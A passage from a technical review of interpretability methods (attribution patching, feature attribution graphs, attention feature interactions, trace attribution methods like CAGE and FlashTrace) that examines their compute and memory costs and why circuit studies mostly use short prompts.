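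Good results on one model are also weak evidence that the estimates will work on another. In π0.5, one of two robot-control models that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, the estimates had no significant correlation with exact patching (r = 0.089). *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the estimates were no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each layer, even though Nanda had suspected that this step was a source of error.

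Long prompts are also harder to pair. *Beyond Patching* stresses that the two prompts must match in length and in how they split into tokens, or the activation differences will reflect accidental changes as well as the intended one. An experimenter can create a matching pair by swapping one name in a long document, but two transcripts from separate agent runs will rarely match.

To check the accuracy of gradient-based estimates, a researcher could place the same short question in texts of increasing length, choose nodes with high, middling and low estimates, and compare those estimates with the exact effects. A basic test would not need much compute, since exact patches on 1,000 nodes of the 8-billion-parameter model at 20,000 tokens would take about 14 minutes of GPU time.

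## How feature graphs grow with prompt length

Attribution patching ranks heads and neurons quickly, but a high score does not show what a component represents. To find out, researchers often build attribution graphs out of features. These graphs also rely on gradients, but each feature being explained needs its own backward pass. Longer prompts have more active features, so compute again grows at least with the square of the length, and memory runs out even sooner.

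### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which several other groups have since reimplemented. For example, a capable model continues the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

1. **Replace the MLP layers with transcoders.** Run the prompt and record which transcoder features are active at each position. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into error nodes, one for each layer and position.
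2. **Freeze the attention patterns.** Hold every attention weight at its value from the original run, along with the factor that rescales each vector before a layer. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
3. **Run one backward pass per target node.** The targets are the most likely next tokens and all the active features. A pass that starts from a "Texas" feature gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that feature.
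4. **Fill a matrix.** Each target has a row and each source a column. An entry is the source's activation multiplied by the gradient, which gives the weight of one edge.
5. **Prune.** Rank the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. Then thin out the remaining edges in a similar way.

If the "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 1.5 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from an error node, its total input is 5. These effects are exact because steps 1 and 2 have removed everything nonlinear between one feature and the next, whereas attribution patching would only approximate them.

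Feature graphs are exact only for the model with transcoders and frozen attention, and the original model may work differently. Researchers therefore check a graph by intervening on the original model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) presented *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, and tested the Dallas example on Google's Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and raised those of "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%.

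Such a check takes only a few forward passes. Training the transcoders takes much more compute. *Circuit Tracing* estimates about 210 GPU-hours for Gemma-2 2B and 3,844 for Gemma-2 9B. But a group trains them only once per model, and the compute required does not depend on the length of the prompts it later studies.

### Nodes, memory and time

Hanna and colleagues point out that the number of active features grows linearly with input length. This slows the attribution step and eventually makes the matrix too large to store.

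Suppose a model has 26 layers, as Gemma-2 2B does, with 50 active features per layer at each token. That makes 1,300 features per token, or 83,200 for a prompt of 64 tokens. A matrix with a row and a column for each feature has 6.9 billion entries and takes 28 GB at four bytes per entry. A prompt 16 times as long, with 1,024 tokens, has 1.3 million features and needs a matrix 256 times as large, which takes 7 TB.

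These figures depend heavily on how sparse the transcoders are. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had an average of 235 active features per token across all layers. The table gives the matrix size for both densities, excluding error and token nodes, which add little.

| Tokens | Nodes at 1,300 per token | Matrix | Nodes at 235 per token | Matrix |
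|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 83,200 | 28 GB | 15,040 | 0.9 GB |
| 1,024 | 1.3 million | 7 TB | 240,640 | 230 GB |
| 20,000 | 26 million | 2,700 TB | 4.7 million | 88 TB |

The sparser transcoder shrinks the matrix about thirtyfold at every length, which lets a researcher study prompts five to six times as long with the same memory. A program could also skip roughly three quarters of the entries, which must be zero because a feature can influence only features in later layers, at the same position or later ones. Even with both savings, the matrix still grows with the square of the prompt length.

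Time is less of an obstacle at moderate lengths. The backward passes skip the MLP layers and compute no gradients for the model's parameters, so counting each as one forward pass probably overestimates the time. With that count and the GPU speed assumed earlier, a full graph for a 2-billion-parameter model with 1,300 features per token would take about 40 seconds for 64 tokens, 3 hours for 1,024 and 11 weeks for 20,000. As in an exact sweep, both the number of passes and the length of each pass grow with the prompt.

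The ranking in step 5 can also become slow. The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* adds up the influence along all paths by inverting the whole matrix, which takes arithmetic that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. At 1,024 tokens, the inversion would take about as much arithmetic as the backward passes. A program can avoid it because all edges run from earlier layers to later ones. It can start at the output and work back one layer at a time, using each edge only once.

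### What a cap on nodes leaves out

Pruning makes a graph easier to read, but it saves no computation if the program has already built the whole graph. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a search that builds only the most important part of the graph. It starts from the output and ranks features by their influence on it. It then computes the inputs to the top features, updates the ranking and repeats until it has explored a set number of nodes, counting anything unexplored as error.

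Version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* limits graphs to 7,500 feature nodes by default, according to its package page. In the worked example, this limit cuts the backward passes for a 1,024-token prompt from three hours to about a minute. If the program records every source for each explored target, the matrix takes 40 GB instead of 7 TB. With a fixed cap, memory grows roughly in proportion to prompt length, and so does compute until attention accounts for most of it.

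The share of features that the program explores shrinks as the prompt grows. A limit of 7,500 features covers 9% of them at 64 tokens, 0.6% at 1,024 and 0.03% at 20,000. Leaving the rest unexplored may do little harm if a small part of the graph carries most of the influence, which Ameisen and colleagues say is typical. But they worked mostly with short prompts, and in a long text the evidence a model uses can be spread more widely.

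Suppose a model gives a simple explanation because hundreds of small cues in a conversation suggest that the user is a beginner. Each cue might have too little influence to be included in the list, even if the cues together determine the answer. A feature can also rank too low because it acts through intermediate features that the search has not yet explored.

Repetition uses up the cap too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the same feature is often active at many neighbouring positions, usually with similar connections. Each copy is a separate node, so a feature for "this is Python code" could take up thousands of places in a long program. (Averaging each feature over a whole turn of a conversation would merge these copies.)

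A low completeness score can be a sign that the cap is too tight. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from known features and tokens rather than error nodes. Because unexplored features count as errors, the score falls when the search stops too early. The researcher can't tell from the score which features are missing or whether they would change the explanation.

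### Published limits and reading time

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists long prompts among the cases where its method fails. As of its publication in March 2025, the team had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens. The paper attributes this partly to engineering and partly to the more basic problem that long prompts can produce more complicated graphs with more steps.

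Several other problems on the list become more likely as texts get longer. Tracing loses some information at each step, so errors build up over long chains of internal reasoning. Each graph explains only one output token, and an answer that develops over several paragraphs may have no single token that determines it. When the model copies a word from earlier in the text, the graph shows little more than an edge from that word to the output.

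Public tools had similar limits that summer. On 6 August, Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that visitors to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, could now make graphs for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Prompts could have at most 64 tokens, but Lin expected to raise the limit soon by improving memory use. Qwen3-4B is a reasoning model, so 64 tokens would hold a question and perhaps the first sentence or two of the model's reasoning.

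The tools have since added support for larger models. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues supported models with up to 14 billion parameters and recommended up to 40 GB of GPU memory for the larger ones. Version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters. Support for larger models does not by itself allow longer prompts, because the size of the matrix depends on the number of active features.

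When the computation succeeds, someone still has to read the graph. Ameisen and colleagues took the graph for a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented organisation and pruned it to different sizes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, a researcher has 55 nodes to interpret and cannot trace the source of 30% of the input to the important ones. This prompt is only a single phrase, and a longer one would probably mean more nodes to interpret, more untraced input, or both, unless most of the extra tokens were irrelevant to the answer.

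*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* says that understanding a graph can take one of its researchers more than an hour, and that longer or more complex prompts can be impossible to understand. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours per prompt. If a 10-token prompt took two hours and reading time grew only in proportion to length, a 1,000-token prompt would take about 200 hours.

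Birardi tried to automate part of this work by running variations of a prompt and grouping features that respond similarly. On five short factual prompts, the grouped graphs had an average completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the full graphs. Birardi had low confidence that the method would work on long chains of thought. AI agents may now be able to do much of the reading, but they cannot recover features that the cap or the pruning has removed.

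### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs and relevance patching both hold attention weights constant, so they show what information a head carried but not why it attended to the positions it did.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the useful part of the explanation, that heads attended to the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

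In a sentence about Aunt Sally, a reader can guess why the head attended where it did. This is harder in long texts. Suppose a project file gives a deadline of 3 May on page 1 and changes it to 10 June on page 40. If the model answers "10 June", the graph will connect the answer to the second date. It won't show whether the model used that date because it revised the first, because it appeared later in the file or because it was next to a word from the question. To predict whether the model will handle the next file correctly, a reader has to tell these explanations apart.

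Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed when they check a graph by intervening on features, so the check misses any effect a feature has by redirecting attention. To find such effects, a researcher has to let the model recompute its attention weights after the intervention.

### Explaining attention through pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to recover some of the missing information. A head's score for an earlier position depends on the residual stream at two places, the position that is looking (the query side) and the position it might look at (the key side). Kamath and colleagues write each residual stream as a sum of features, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild an activation from a few active features. The score then splits into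 one term for each pair of features:

**score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)**, plus terms for biases and errors.

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the looking position, and bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the other position. The vectors vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of the two features, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. A large positive term means this pair of features increased the head's attention to the other position.

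For Aunt Sally, the method found that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the effect of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only on where those heads attended, Haiku suggested generic aunts' names instead. For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. The method could not fully explain how the "correct answer" features arose, because error nodes obscured the inputs those features received from other tokens.

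Ameisen and colleagues had predicted a "quadratic explosion" in the complexity of explanations of this kind. With 50 active features at each position, one score has 50 × 50 = 2,500 terms, and doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of terms. The number of terms also grows with prompt length if a researcher wants to explain more than one score. The table shows the number of terms for a single attention head.

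| What the researcher explains | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position's score for one other | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| The last position's scores for the whole text | 160,000 | 2.6 million | 50 million |
| All scores | 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 500 billion |

Researchers rarely need to do the work in the bottom row. They can start from an important edge in the graph, find the attention heads that carried it, and examine only those heads at the two positions the edge connects. This takes only the work in the top row, however long the text is.

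But a single score is not enough to explain why a head attended to one position more than the others. The softmax normalizes scores across all positions, so a passage can receive high attention because the other positions scored poorly. Kamath and colleagues also compute terms for those other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. In the project file, the important one is the old deadline, and a researcher would have to know to look for it among thousands of positions.

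Word order also causes difficulty, because many models rotate the queries and keys to build relative position into the attention scores, and the features do not contain that information. Kamath and colleagues say the method can be extended to such models, but their analysis of Aunt Sally leaves position out. They note that if the text mentions several aunts, the model should probably attend to the most recent one. A preference for recent text is one of the three possible explanations for the answer "10 June".

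The method also requires identifying which heads carried each edge, and this is hard to do with ordinary transcoder graphs. Between two features, information can pass through any one of the heads in each layer or bypass them. With 8 heads per layer and 10 layers in between, there are 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible paths, before counting the token positions the information could pass through.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through several heads in parallel, but never in sequence. The drawback is that effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. All of the published examples use a sentence or a short question.

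### How many earlier positions matter

Long prompts may be more manageable than the size of the full matrix implies. The pruned graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* often have nodes in all layers at the final position, but usually only in the early layers at earlier positions. Much of the computation seems to happen at the final position, after the model has retrieved relevant information from the rest of the text.

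If this also holds for long texts, a program could ignore the later layers at all earlier positions. Keeping only the first 8 of 26 layers at those positions would reduce the 1,024-token matrix from 7 TB to about 0.7 TB. But the matrix would still grow with the square of the length, because each extra token would add 400 features.

The graph's growth would slow only if most positions dropped out of it entirely. A few passages would then contain nearly all the important features, so a capped search would lose little, and a 20,000-token graph might be no harder to read than a short one. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by five organisations, lists as an open question whether graphs for thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens would be dominated by a few positions or spread over many. It also reports that error nodes often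 prevent researchers from tracing important circuits in the graphs they can already build.

Frozen attention may account for part of the pattern. A feature in a middle layer at an earlier position might matter only because it makes a head attend to that position, as the "correct answer" features did in the multiple-choice question. With attention frozen, that influence has no edge in the graph, and pruning removes the node. Similarly, in a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" showed almost no influence on the predicted acronym, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly through attention. If many features do, these graphs show too few features at earlier positions, and the error could be larger in long texts, where heads can attend to far more positions.

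## Why most circuit studies use short prompts

Compute seems to be one reason for using short prompts, since exact sweeps, gradient estimates and feature graphs all need more compute or memory as the text grows. But researchers also choose short prompts when a much longer one would take only minutes to analyse, so they must have other reasons too.

### Prompt lengths in published studies

The standard test case in circuit research is indirect object identification. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) includes the 14-token version "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) uses similar sentences of about 15 tokens. In another common task, greater-than, the model must give a later year. For example, any ending above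 41 is correct for "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17".

Prompts that test factual recall can be shorter still. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) illustrate earlier work on recall with the prompt "Beat music is owned by". Their own experiments used longer inputs, including short stories and a news article. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer passages of about 10,000 tokens.

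| Task | Study | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, single sentence | Variengien and Winsor; Franco and colleagues | 5–10 |
| Greater-than | Haklay and colleagues | 12 |
| Indirect object identification | Haklay and colleagues; Franco and colleagues | about 15 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Haklay and colleagues | 21 |
| Tests of AtP* | Kramár and colleagues | up to about 40 |
| Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | up to about 100 |
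| Questions about a story | Variengien and Winsor | about 230 |
| Translating a news article | Variengien and Winsor | about 650 |
| Counting records in a long passage | Shan and colleagues | about 10,000 |

Most of these counts come from example prompts, and the figures for the story and the article are estimates from the number of words. The table is a selection rather than a systematic survey.

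### What compute explains

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and accepts 1,024 tokens. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, an exact sweep of every head at every position of a full-length prompt would take about 80 seconds, or under 15 minutes at a tenth of that speed. The compute required is therefore too small to restrict studies of this model's heads to 15-token sentences.

Faster methods have not led to longer prompts either. Haklay and colleagues estimate effects with gradients, and their longest example has 21 tokens. Franco and colleagues trace each circuit from a single forward pass and need no comparison prompt. They still kept the 15-token task, which they describe as a standard benchmark with well-studied circuits.

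Neurons and complete feature graphs already take a lot of compute to study at about a thousand tokens, so compute does limit prompt length for them. But it can't be why studies of heads and layers in small models use short prompts.

### Lining up the positions

A template keeps the two prompts of a pair aligned, but two versions of an ordinary document rarely line up. If one version describes an event in six words and the other in nine, every later token shifts by about three positions.

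Researchers also need positions to match across examples, because they average scores over hundreds of prompts. The fourth token might be a name in one sentence and "and" in the next. Even a fixed template can fail with a new tokenizer. Llama 3 8B splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit, so the greater-than prompt, which stops after the first two digits of a year, is unnatural for it. Haklay and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B had 0% accuracy on the task, while GPT-2 Small had 100%.

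A common workaround is to add up each edge's scores over all positions, which lets opposite effects cancel. It can also rank an edge with small effects at every position above one with a large effect at a single position. In GPT-2 Small, on the John-and-Mary task, allowing scores to cancel replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% from normal variation between subsets of the data.

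Haklay and colleagues avoid adding over all positions by using a schema, which is an ordered list of named spans that together cover the whole prompt. In a greater-than prompt, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the span for the subject, although they differ in length. The procedure works as follows:

1. **Score the edges between individual tokens.** Within one position, the score is the usual product of an activation change and a gradient. For an edge between positions, replace one query, key or value, recompute the head's output exactly, and multiply the change in that output by its gradient.
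2. **Divide each prompt into the schema's spans.** The hand-made schema for the John-and-Mary task has nine, including one for each mention of a name.
3. **Add the scores between each pair of spans**, then average over the examples.
4. **Build the circuit backwards from the output.** At each step, add the edge with the largest absolute score that leads into a node already in the circuit.
5. **Test the circuit.** Convert the spans back into tokens, disable every edge outside the circuit and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

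The researchers used 500 examples per task to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. Besides the two tasks above, they studied sentences from Winobias, a test of gender bias, in which Llama 3 8B matches a pronoun to the wrong profession because of a stereotype.

| Task | Model | Average number of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | about 424,000 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 Small | 593,000 |
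| Indirect object identification | Llama 3 8B | 25.7 million |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Llama 3 8B | 33.8 million |

These graphs treat each head and each MLP layer as one node, so they are much coarser than graphs of neurons or features. For GPT-2 Small, the number of edges on a prompt of T tokens is

**32,491T + 216T(T + 1)**.

The first part counts edges within a position. The second counts three edges (query, key and value) for every pair of positions in each of the 144 heads. The total is about 260 million edges at 1,024 tokens. The same count for Llama 3 8B is about 650 billion at 20,000 tokens.

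Circuits that distinguished positions were much smaller for the same faithfulness (how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour), with orders of magnitude fewer edges on the greater-than task. Part of this gain comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores position must include an edge at every position even if it matters at only one. The advantage should therefore grow with prompt length, although the experiments only used prompts of up to about 21 tokens.

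The choice of spans affects how faithful the circuits are. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas, and its first schema for the greater-than task put all four digits of the starting year in one span. Small circuits built from that schema were less faithful than those built from the hand-made schema, which separates the last two digits. When the researchers also told Claude which tokens had strong gradients, it separated the digits too, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as the hand-made ones.

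A schema makes examples comparable, but it doesn't save computation, because the method still scores all the edges between tokens first. A schema also requires every example to have the same spans in the same order. Even in the John-and-Mary task, the two orders of names needed separate schemas and datasets. Two reasoning traces in which a model tries different approaches, backtracks and checks its work would rarely fit a single useful schema.

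The need to match prompts explains why researchers prefer templates to natural text. It explains less well why the templates are short, because an experimenter can add the same long passage to every prompt and the prompts will stay aligned.

### One-token answers

A logit difference compares two possible next tokens, so it suits questions with one-token answers. Variengien and Winsor required one-token answers in all their datasets. They also required different questions about the same story to have different answers, so that one token shows which question the model answered.

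Natural text often lacks a token that shows the model's choice. For example, a model can process the Winobias sentence "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them" without having to name a profession. Haklay and colleagues had to add "The pronoun she refers to the" so that the next token would show which profession the model chose.

This requirement limits the output more than the input, since even a 10,000-token document can end in a question with a one-word answer. It explains the lack of circuit studies on long answers well, but is less able to explain the lack of studies on long prompts.

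### Reading time and habit

Interpreting a circuit also takes time, and a person can spend more than an hour on a single feature graph. Franco and colleagues' method finds signals, which are directions through which one component influences where a head attends. They say it finds too many to interpret by hand, even on 15-token sentences, so they had a language model describe each signal and tested whether the description fitted new examples better than random ones.

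By this test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small had a reliable description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. These figures may rise as the models that write the descriptions improve. For now, a researcher who wants a complete account has many signals left to explain, and a longer prompt would probably add more.

But reading time can't explain the prompts in Haklay and colleagues' study, which measures how well circuits reproduce behaviour and mostly doesn't examine what their components do. Habit may matter more there. A new method is easier to judge on a task with a known circuit, so researchers reuse the same few sentences. The models' abilities also limit the choice of task, because researchers usually keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. In Variengien and Winsor's tests, GPT-2 Small could answer simple questions about a story, but only models with more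 than 6 billion parameters exceeded 70% accuracy on every task.

Researchers rarely explain their choice of prompt length, so any ranking of these causes is a judgement. For studies of heads and layers in small models, the main cause is probably that short prompts make it easy to set up a clean contrast with a known answer. Compute matters most to researchers who want a detailed circuit for a long text.

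### What longer studies gave up

Variengien and Winsor gathered 15 datasets in which a model must find or recall a piece of information, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In each experiment they patched the whole residual stream at one layer, but only at the last token. The number of patches therefore depended on the number of layers, not on the prompt's length.

Suppose one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while another tells a story set in Cusco and asks for the main character's job. A researcher copies the final-token activation from the Valencia prompt into the run on the Cusco prompt. In Pythia-2.8B, this kind of patch had almost no effect when applied before layer 13. When it was applied around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, which in this example gives "Cusco".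 After layer 27, the model gave the first prompt's own answer, "Valencia".

The middle-layer effect was strong in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. It also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. When only the last token is patched, the other positions don't have to match, so the prompts can differ in length and layout.

As a tradeoff, the main experiment shows little about how the model processes the question at earlier tokens or which heads find the answer in the story. The result was still useful. Variengien and Winsor inserted misleading text that cut Pythia-12B's accuracy on questions about the city to 15.5%. Patching in the final-token activation from one trusted prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%.

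In September 2026, Shan and colleagues reported experiments that looked at more places in a much longer text, with up to ten short records scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B had to count the records, either directly or after a reasoning trace that listed them. To make comparison prompts, the researchers replaced the records with ordinary text of the same length, which kept all the positions aligned.

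They ranked attention heads by how much they attended to the records, then disabled the top heads on new prompts. When the models answered directly, these heads spread their attention over many records. Disabling 32 of them changed Qwen's answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers.

When the models wrote a trace, the top heads attended mainly to the next record on the list. Disabling them raised the failure rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, while disabling random heads raised it by only 10 and 7. The effect on the final count is harder to interpret, because disabling random heads for the rest of the trace also raised the failure rate there, by 37 points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma.

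Another test supports the idea that the trace carries a running count. In traces without numbers, the researchers copied one item's activations over those of the item before it. If they copied the sixth item's activations over the fifth's, for example, a model that relied on this count should skip the sixth record and list the seventh. Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the patch used the item's own activations, Qwen skipped ahead in 0 trials and Gemma in 2.

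These are causal results at 10,000 tokens, but they cover only the places the researchers chose to test. A head that matters without attending to the records would not appear in the ranking. The copied activations contain both the count and the content of the record, so the experiment can't show which one guides the next step. Shan and colleagues left the circuit that updates the count to future work. They also analysed only trace items that their software could identify and excluded passages where the model reflected on its own work.

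### Whether short-prompt circuits carry over

Researchers could study a short example and apply the result to long texts if circuits stayed the same as prompts grew, but evidence from short prompts suggests caution. Franco and colleagues wrote the John-and-Mary task in 15 wordings and two name orders, with 100 examples of each combination. They traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many connections and signals they shared.

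None of the three models had one circuit that covered the whole task. Circuits split mainly by the order of the names in GPT-2 Small, but by wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly, and its circuits for prompts with the same wording differed nearly as much as circuits across the whole dataset.

In GPT-2 Small, the difference seems to come from how the model identifies the right name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, the model lacks that cue and relies on more general signs of sentence structure. The same head in layer 9 copies the name in both cases, but it receives very different signals. A list of important heads could therefore stay the same on a new prompt even though the mechanism has changed.

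Variengien and Winsor found a similar contrast in Pythia-2.8B. The broad division between processing the question and finding the answer was stable, but different prompts shared on average only 18% of the components with the largest direct effects, compared with 83% for repeated measurements on the same prompts. Some heads helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. Coarse descriptions may therefore carry over to long prompts better than detailed circuits do.

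Franco and colleagues' sentences all have about 15 tokens, so these results don't test the effect of length directly. If reversing two names can change the mechanism, thousands of extra tokens might change it too, especially if they contain competing names. But unrelated text might leave the important part of the computation unchanged.

Behaviour changes with prompt length. When Gemma-4-E4B counted five records in thinking mode, it was right every time in 1,000-token passages but only 43% of the time in 20,000-token passages. The same mechanism may have become less reliable, or the model may have used a different one. Shan and colleagues ran their main causal tests on passages of about 10,000 tokens, so those tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

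A direct test could start with a known circuit in GPT-2 Small and add filler until the 15-token sentence becomes a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. Some prompts would have the filler before the sentence and others between the two mentions of the giver, to separate the effect of total length from that of distance. In a schema, the filler could be one extra span. The test would then check whether the original circuit still reproduces the model's answers, using only prompts that the full model still gets right. If the circuit fails on those prompts, the model must be using something that was not found with the short sentence.

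## Attributing a long answer when the trace is held fixed

In a fixed-trace analysis, the researcher keeps the written tokens fixed and asks which earlier tokens or activations made the later ones more likely. One forward pass over the finished text gives a probability for every written token. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a pass over a 4,200-token text takes about 0.14 seconds. Writing the same text one token at a time would take at least 20 seconds, because the GPU has to read all the parameters for each token.

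Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, put the question in exact form. They score a written response y to a prompt x by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

**F(x, y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)**

They then mask part of the prompt and score the same response again. The drop in F is the joint effect of the masked tokens. Although the response is fixed, its activations can differ between the two runs because each position still attends to the prompt.

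### Credit stops at the model's own words

Suppose a prompt says that a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and that 6 pens are broken. The model writes "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 6 = 90" and answers "90". If a researcher changes 12 to 15 in the prompt but keeps the trace, the model will probably still answer 90, because it can copy the number from the trace. The test attributes the answer almost entirely to the trace and hardly at all to "12", even though the model would have written a different trace without "12" in the prompt.

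Pan, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026, ICML oral). As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of key prompt tokens that the method ranked in the top tenth of the prompt fell from 26% to below 10%. These figures come from a single example, but the cause is general: each new token depends most directly on the text just before it.

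A long trace also has many output tokens to explain, and most attribution methods explain them one at a time. Pan and colleagues say that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token output.

### Passing credit back through a graph

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) describes CAGE, a method that deals with the first problem. The nodes of its attribution graph are pieces of text, usually sentences, rather than features inside the model. An existing attribution method scores how much each sentence influenced every later one. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.

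It then follows the influence back to the prompt by multiplying the shares along each path and adding the products. In this example, the prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning before its answer.

| | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on the reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Direct influence on the answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
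| Total influence on the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | – |

The first total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. The second prompt sentence has three times the direct influence of the first, but the first has more total influence once CAGE includes the path through the reasoning. For a whole trace, the totals are A(I − A)⁻¹, where A is the matrix of direct shares and I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct influence alone, using five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On school-level maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, CAGE spread credit over the relevant sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. Under this measure, a good explanation gives every relevant sentence a similar share, though the model may not have used them equally. CAGE also did better in every comparison in the main deletion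 tests, which measure how quickly the response becomes less likely as sentences are masked, starting with the highest-ranked. The average gains were smaller, at 11% to 16%.

The totals are estimates, because no run measures the effect of a whole path. Multiplying the shares assumes influence passes through each sentence in proportion to those shares, and setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative scores without rescaling made the totals grow very large or change sign from step to step.

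*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits linear equations that predict each unit's log-probability from the units before it. Its default test removes one unit at a time. On five datasets and four reasoning models, this test predicted the models' behaviour better than the alternatives did, but like single patches, it can miss a fact that the trace states twice.

### How FlashTrace explains many tokens at once

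CAGE still needs scores for every generated sentence. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, saves computation by treating the whole answer as one target:

1. **Run the model once** on the prompt, reasoning and answer, and keep the activations.
2. **Add up the target vectors.** At each layer, sum the vectors at all the answer tokens into one vector, Y.
3. **Add up each source's contribution.** An attention head sends a source token's vector v to each answer token, multiplied by an attention weight. If three answer tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for that source, the total contribution Z is 0.6v. The program processes v once, however many answer tokens there are.
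4. **Score the contribution.** The score is the amount by which Y would shrink without Z, or zero if Y would grow. Size here means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If Y is (3, 1) and Z is (2, 0), removing Z reduces the size from 4 to 2, so the score is 2.
5. **Turn the scores into shares** and combine them across heads and layers.
6. **Pass the credit back.** Make the reasoning tokens the new target, weighted by the shares they received, and repeat steps 2 to 5.

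Suppose the first round gives 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning. If the second round traces 40% of the reasoning's credit to the prompt, the prompt's total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The other 54% remains in the reasoning. Further rounds would trace more of it, but the main experiments use only one extra round.

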